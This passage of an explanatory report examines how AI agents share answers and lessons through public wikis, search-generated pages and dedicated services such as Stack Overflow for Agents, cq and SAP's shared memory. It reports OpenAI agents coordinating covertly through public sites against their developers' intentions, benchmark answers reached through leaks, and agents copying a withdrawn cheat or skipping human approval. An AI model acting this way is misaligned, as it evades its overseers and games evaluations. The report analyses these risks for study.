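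Errors could easily have spread, though. The agents didn't necessarily know which part of a question would change in the next round. One task began by asking how common tobacco use was in the United States in 1990. If a later round asked about 1991, the posted figure would still be accurate but for the wrong year, and an agent with 65 seconds left would have little time to notice. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* found that agents were most likely to adopt misleading material when they saw it just before writing their conclusions.

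Anyone can look for such a mistake, because the researchers published their data and Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, converted it into a searchable database. An investigator could start with the questions for which agents posted different answers, check those answers against official statistics, and see whether later agents repeated a wrong figure. The wiki recorded the real time of each edit, so the posts can be put in order. The dates in the agents' names wouldn't help with this, since each agent had apparently received a random date as the current one.

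Two agents posting the same wrong figure wouldn't prove that one copied the other, since both might have misread the same government table. The best evidence of copying would be a later post that credited an earlier one, or a shared mistake so odd that two agents were unlikely to make it separately.

Deleting a page might not have removed an error on it. A human moderator first cleaned up the wiki on 2 June. When more pages started to disappear later that month, agents made backup copies and told others where to find them. Each copy would have included any wrong answers in the original.

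Willison also asks how so many agents came to use the same obscure wiki. They may have found it by searching. The researchers aren't sure whether the tasks were part of training, but if they were, agents that used the wiki may have earned higher rewards, and the model could have learned where to look. New agents would then have known about the site from training and retrieved the answers from it.

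The time limits make the wiki a poor guide to how often agents copy in everyday work. A coding agent rarely has to respond within a minute, and it can usually run a solution before using it. The agents in the wiki case also had unusually good reason to trust what they found, because the posts answered the exact questions they faced. A programmer's agent will more often find a solution to a slightly different problem.

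### OpenAI's response and the other sites

OpenAI's employees seem to have discovered the posts in June. Visits from addresses registered to the company began on 21 June, and the agents stopped posting the next day, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. OpenAI said nothing publicly until Reuters reported the story in September. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints the company's full statement. In it, OpenAI called the episode an instance of misalignment, its term for models acting against their developers' intentions, and said that it resembled others the company had already made public. OpenAI added that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such incidents and that it was working on one.

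OpenAI's statement didn't mention whether the agents had shared wrong answers. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that it also left out when the company had learned of the posts. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but wouldn't say when. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*, OpenAI disputed the description of the activity as hacking and said it hadn't reviewed the researchers' report before publication.

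Within a week, other people had found more sites. Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) appeared on 10 September, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed* mentions two later investigations that identified 18 and 23 sites. The affected sites included a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher in Massachusetts created in 2008 and link-shortening services at two universities. The investigators connected the sites by looking for identical strings of data, similar usernames and the same obscure questions, such as one about cancer in Iowa.

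That method is good at finding agents that worked on the same tasks, but it can't show that one agent read another's post, because agents with the same question would produce similar text anyway. The evidence for many of these sites is also thin. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a group of volunteers who traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. Most finds were just a handful of posts, and the volunteers couldn't identify the company behind most of the agents.

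The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, searched its own systems and found edits that it believes OpenAI's agents made, but no sign that the text was reused. The foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) reports that almost all the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, where editors can practise, and that none was on a page that general readers would see. Some agents also kept notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool, as the agents on DSEWiki had at first done with their links. The foundation found no evidence that agents had used its sites to coordinate. It believes the same agents sent millions of automated requests for data, so they were reading a great deal, though mostly material that people had written.

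The closest thing to a complete case happened off the public web, in the Google DeepMind mathematics run that Clark described. The researchers could trace the false proofs from one agent to the next because they owned both the shared library and the agents.

### Search queries that become web pages

Agents can leave text for other agents just by searching, because some commercial websites create a permanent page for every query a visitor enters. Anthropic noticed this in 2026 while testing Claude on BrowseComp, a benchmark of research questions whose answers are hard to find online. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* discusses Anthropic's findings and compares the pages to the scent trails of ants. An ant that finds food marks its path, and other ants follow the marks and add their own. Biologists call this way of coordinating without direct communication stigmergy.

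The pages can contain an earlier agent's guess, even if they don't contain an answer. Suppose a question asks for a novelist who trained as a vet and later lived in Portugal. One agent guesses the wrong name and enters it into a shop's search box together with the clues. The shop creates a page whose address and title contain both. A second agent that searches for the clues may find this page and mistake the first agent's guess for evidence that the name fits.

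Agents working on the same question are especially likely to find such pages, because the question limits how they can sensibly break it up. They enter similar queries, so the traces collect where later agents will look. Fan and colleagues found that search agents often put their own guesses into their queries. If two agents also run the same model, one could treat the other's guess as independent support for its own, even though both guesses came from the same training.

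It's unclear whether the traces have ever misled an agent. In the example that the post quotes from Anthropic, the agent wrote that other agents had searched for the same puzzle, "leaving cached query trails on commercial websites that are NOT actual content matches". It understood that the AI-written text it had retrieved was not evidence for an answer. A commenter on the post asked how a later agent might use the knowledge that others had searched before it. According to the post, Anthropic probably didn't publish enough detail to tell whether agents that saw the traces settled on the same search paths sooner than those that didn't.

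Leaked material seems to have had little effect on Anthropic's scores. The *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* corrects the model's BrowseComp results after an improved check flagged 11 answers that a team of agents had reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran these questions, the agents still answered eight correctly, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The other three answers may have depended on the leaks, though agents don't always give the same answer twice. The correction isn't specifically about search traces, so it doesn't show how much they contributed.

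Leaks can matter more on the questions they affect. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) examined agents that found benchmark data on the Hugging Face website during the test. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. This is unusually clear evidence that retrieved pages changed agents' answers on the open web. But the pages were published data sets, not the work of other agents, and they made the agents more accurate.

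Researchers could test search traces in the same way, by giving agents the same questions with and without the automatically created pages. The number of correct answers might hardly change, so they would need to compare the wrong ones. If the traces mislead agents, those that can see them should give the same wrong answers more often. Blocking the pages may be difficult, since Anthropic found that a list of forbidden addresses wasn't enough, presumably because new queries keep creating pages. The post suggests checking a new benchmark's questions against such sites before any agent has attempted them. Researchers could then compare any pages that appear later with the queries in the agents' logs.

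## Deployed services for sharing solutions between agents

The agents on DSEWiki exchanged answers on a website that people had built for their own use. Several organisations now run services designed as shared sources for agents, where a coding agent can look up a problem before it starts work and add what it learns afterwards.

Context Hub, a project of the AI researcher Andrew Ng, gives agents the least freedom to write. It supplies current documentation for APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another, because models' knowledge of them is often out of date. According to a copy of the project's instructions on ecosyste.ms, an agent that finds a mistake can attach a note to the document or send the maintainers a vote for or against it. The note reappears in later sessions but stays on the agent's own computer, so an error in it doesn't reach other users.

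In *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work*, Ng reports that the collection grew from under 100 documents to almost 1,000 in a week, and that his team was building a research agent to help write more. A mistake in a document, including one made by that agent, will reach everyone who fetches it, but a maintainer can correct it for later readers with one edit. Ng describes the feedback feature as early-stage.

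Stack Overflow, which bans AI-written answers on its main site, opened a separate site for agents in June 2026. It has three kinds of post: unsolved questions, "today I learned" notes about a particular fix, and Blueprints, or designs for a whole type of system (Stack Overflow, 2026). According to PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*, agents use the notes and Blueprints more than the questions. Blueprints also carry the most risk. The company warns that "one bad Blueprint can mislead every agent building that kind of thing".

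Each agent on the site belongs to a person with a Stack Overflow account, and the agent's record affects that person's reputation. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* (2026) reports that a person must approve each post. According to the announcement, though, this rule is an instruction in the file agents use to learn how the site works, so an agent might not follow it. The approver is also the agent's own operator, who may not know enough about the problem to understand the post fully. MoltOverflow, a smaller site, lets agents ask, answer and vote in much the same way (mcp.directory, *moltoverflow*).

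### Following an entry through cq

Mozilla.ai, a sister company of the maker of the Firefox browser, is developing cq as an open standard that any company's agents can use. Wilson (2026), in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons*, describes the plan and gives an example entry. In it, an agent discovers that the payment service Stripe returns the code 200, which normally means success, even when it has refused a request because it has received too many. The advice in the entry is to check the response for an error message, whatever the code.

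The agent writes a summary, an explanation and a recommended action, adds tags such as "payments", and saves the entry on its own machine with a confidence of 0.5. To share the entry, the agent sends it to a team server, where it waits for a person's approval. *cq*, an independent review of one version of the code, confirms that other agents can find only approved entries on the server. But the reviewer didn't find the automatic checks for personal data, hidden instructions and poor quality that Mozilla.ai describes in *Architecture*, its design document.

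Human reviewers can't verify much either. Wilson acknowledges that they can judge whether an entry looks correct, safe and generally useful, but can't reproduce the conditions in which the agent encountered the problem.

Another agent, asked to add Stripe payments to a shop, searches by tag and gets a list of entries ranked by relevance multiplied by confidence. The agent can then confirm an entry that works, which adds 0.1 to the entry's confidence, or flag one that is wrong or out of date, which subtracts 0.15.

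If Stripe later corrects its code, users could flag the outdated entry. Wilson also proposes that the entry's confidence would start to fall after 90 days without a new confirmation, and that somebody could publish a replacement for the old entry to point to. The reviewed version had a field for the replacement but no expiry policy.

None of this changes the code that agents have already written. Under Wilson's plan, an organisation that contributed to an entry in the public collection would hear when somebody flags or replaces it, but agents that had only used the entry would not. Contributing organisations would also keep their originals, since publishing an entry makes a copy, so withdrawing the public entry wouldn't withdraw those. Wilson has a good reason for this, because the advice may still be right for an organisation's own systems.

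So far, strangers' agents have few opportunities to mislead one another through cq, though errors can spread sooner within a team. When Mozilla.ai launched its hosted service, it announced in *cq exchange* that outsiders could not yet add to the public collection, and its *Introduction* to cq still lists community entries as a future feature.

### Following an entry at SAP

The German software company SAP runs a shared memory for coding agents in selected internal teams. Dhanyamraju and Raghav (2026), in *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents*, describe how the system collects lessons without relying on agents to submit them.

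Suppose an internal service fails because of a temporary problem, and an agent that sees the failure concludes that programs should wait 15 seconds for the service to respond. The agent writes this conclusion in the project's notes. When it finishes the task, a script compares the notes with an earlier copy, extracts the change with a few lines of context, and asks the developer for permission to send it.

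Next, one AI agent rewrites the change as a question and answer, or discards it if it lacks context. A security scan checks for passwords, personal data, unsafe code and risky packages. Another agent searches for similar memories and can reject the new one as a duplicate. The false lesson about the timeout could pass every step because it is new, clear and looks harmless. Dhanyamraju and Raghav acknowledge that a memory that is "incorrect but not suspicious" may get through, since the system never solved the original problem and doesn't check that the advice works elsewhere.

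The developers tested the security scan on 56 invented cases, three times each, and it never accepted an unsafe entry. But they also wrote the cases and decided what counted as a correct response, so the cases may miss the same problems the scan misses. The test covered security and privacy rather than ordinary technical mistakes.

Each memory gets a trust score from 0 to 10, based on its examples, caveats, age and votes. The examples and caveats count before anyone has voted, so a wrong lesson with a neat example can start ahead of a correct one without. For the votes, the system calculates

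B = (vR + mC) / (v + m)

where v is the number of votes and R is the share in favour. C is the share expected in advance, and m determines how many votes it takes to move away from that expectation. If C is 0.5 and m is 10, two votes in favour raise B only to 0.58, while 100 votes with 90% in favour raise it to 0.86. A couple of early votes therefore can't make a memory look proven.

If the timeout advice causes trouble, agents and developers can vote against it to lower its score. Other agents continue to receive it until enough votes come in. Voting is an extra step after the work is done, so an agent may skip it unless its instructions encourage voting. A lower score affects only later searches, so programs that already wait 15 seconds will continue to do so unless someone changes them.

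### Measured benefits

The strongest measurements come from Agent KB, which is a research system rather than a public service. It improved bug fixing in the tests described earlier. Tang and colleagues also tested it on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require research and several steps of reasoning. As in the bug-fixing tests, the agent gets a second attempt, with advice from two helper agents that look up records of similar work.

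In one example, an agent had to find the distance between two atoms in a protein. Without the store, it read the wrong lines of the data file, measured atoms in the surrounding solvent and answered 0.961 ångströms. The store supplied a rule to use only the lines for the protein's atoms and to compare the result with known bond lengths. With that rule, the agent correctly answered 1.456 ångströms.

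The rule is safer to reuse because it includes a check. It would still mislead an agent that needed the distance to a drug molecule attached to the protein, because the file normally lists a drug's atoms on the lines the rule excludes.

With the store, GPT-4.1's score on GAIA rose from 55.15% to 61.21%, a gain of ten questions. In another comparison, which counted a question as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, GPT-4.1 gained nine questions and Claude 3.7 gained four. However, the version of Agent KB used there also had other improvements, such as corrections to the format of answers. Tang and colleagues also report a gain of 18.79 percentage points for GPT-4.1, but that figure compares three attempts with the store to one attempt without it.

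SAP has published figures on use but not yet on benefits. By 22 July 2026, developers had contributed 900 lessons, of which 483 had produced a total of 1,144 memories. Developers looked at some of the 417 lessons that produced none and found that almost all repeated knowledge the system already had. Dhanyamraju and Raghav are still evaluating whether the memories make agents better at their work.

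There is less evidence about the other services. EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026) reports that people registered new agents at up to ten times the earlier rate, which shows interest but doesn't show that the agents' code improved. Wilson writes that the Stripe entry would save an agent about 12,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) and four minutes, but those numbers come from an imagined scenario.

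None of these results shows how often agents repeated an error from the store, or whether their solutions became more alike. Both can happen while the success rate rises. Ten more correct answers on GAIA could mean that the agent gained ten and lost none, or gained fifteen and lost five to the same bad record. A list of the questions that the agent solved only without the store would help distinguish these cases.

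Wilson lists homogenization as one of cq's open risks and suggests that the system needs some way to reward new approaches. The ranking rules may instead favour established ones. Stack Overflow's instructions for agents, as listed on skills.sh, recommend trying the relevant post with the highest trust score first. That post then gets more users, whose favourable reports can raise its score further, while an equally good alternative may get hardly any users.

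### What ten confirmations are worth

After using a post on Stack Overflow for Agents, an agent reports that it worked as written, worked with changes or didn't work. The blog post *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents* says these reports count for more than votes, but also points out that agents can wrongly believe they have succeeded. Even an accurate report can mislead, since every agent that tried the function `find_user` on ordinary names would report that it worked as written.

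Like votes, confirmations are weaker evidence when the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half of all new entries are wrong. An agent that tries an entry confirms it 90% of the time if it is correct and 30% of the time if it is wrong, because its tests sometimes miss the error. The table shows the chance that an entry is wrong if every agent that tried it has confirmed it.

| Confirmations | Independent agents | Agents with a shared blind spot | Agents that all run the same test |
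|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 16.9% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 16.7% | 25% |

Independent agents miss errors at random, so ten of them would almost never all miss the same one.

In the next column, a fifth of the wrong entries contain an error that these agents' tests can't detect, perhaps because the agents run the same model. The agents confirm those entries 90% of the time, the same rate as for correct entries, and the other wrong entries 15% of the time. On average they still confirm 30% of wrong entries, so each agent is as reliable as before. But after ten confirmations, there is still a one-in-six chance that the entry is wrong. Even a thousand confirmations wouldn't lower that chance, because the first few already rule out the errors that the agents can detect.

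In the last column, the agents all copied the test that came with the entry and got the same result, so their ten confirmations provide no more evidence than one would.

Mozilla.ai's design partly accounts for this. In *Architecture*, three confirmations from three independent organisations outweigh 800 from two. That makes sense if each organisation tests in its own way, but all three may use the same model. The design therefore also records each confirming agent's model family and gives the breakdown to agents that retrieve the entry. The breakdown is less useful than it might be because models from different companies share many errors, and it doesn't show whether the agents copied a test.

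The reviewed code was much simpler. Every confirmation added 0.1 to an entry's score, whoever gave it, so five were enough to raise a new entry from 0.5 to 1.0. Two more confirmations would outweigh a flag, even if the agent that raised the flag had a working exploit.

SAP allows one vote per account on each memory, counting agents and people separately, so ten colleagues whose agents run the same model count as ten voters. The formula for B treats each vote as new evidence. Dhanyamraju and Raghav note that they haven't checked the trust score against agents' actual success.

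SAP's rejected duplicates might contain better evidence than the votes. A duplicate lesson is independent confirmation if the agent reached the same conclusion without having seen the memory, but it adds no evidence if the agent copied the memory. The system could distinguish these cases by recording which memories an agent had retrieved before it wrote the lesson.

### Provenance, expiry and recall

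A provenance record shows where an entry came from and who has approved or changed it. Stack Overflow for Agents provides part of such a record by showing the votes and reports behind a post's trust score, and SAP can trace a memory to its contributor. In cq, the code review found no link from an entry to the session in which the agent learned the lesson, so a reader who doubts the entry can't go back to the original evidence. None of the services has published a test of whether checking these records helps agents avoid bad entries.

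Expiry dates are mostly still a proposal. Mozilla.ai's design would lower the confidence assigned to entries that nobody has confirmed recently and remove those that nobody has searched for or confirmed within a set period. These rules are better at removing unused entries than wrong ones. A popular mistake would remain because each search or mistaken confirmation restarts the period, and a correct warning about a rare problem could be removed before somebody needs it.

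SAP already includes a memory's age in its trust score but is still evaluating how well the system keeps memories up to date. In the closest experiment, Xiong and colleagues deleted stored solutions for poor results rather than age, and even that could backfire when a language model judged the results. Age alone is even weaker evidence that an entry is wrong.

Recall, meaning a warning to everyone who has already used a bad entry, is the least developed of the three. It requires a list of those users. The cq design stores the time of an entry's latest search but not who searched. SAP's agents have to log in, so the company could in principle keep one. To prevent managers from using the system to monitor employees, Dhanyamraju and Raghav recommend keeping names separate and revealing them only for documented security or compliance investigations. The system might be able to issue a recall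 without names by sending the warning to the project.

Agents also don't necessarily use the entries they read. Software projects usually list the packages they depend on, so automatic tools can warn them when a package has a known vulnerability. An agent that adapts a few lines from a shared entry leaves no such record. If agents wrote the entry's identifier next to the code or in the commit message, a search could find most of the affected projects, though it would miss copies where somebody had removed the identifier.

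The service also has to decide what to do with the bad entry. Labelling it as withdrawn may not be enough, since most agents in Vaid's experiment still copied a cheat after a notice that its acceptance had been reversed. Mozilla.ai's plan for unused entries, which is to hide them from searches but keep the records, might work better. Agents could then no longer copy the entry, but people could still investigate where it came from.
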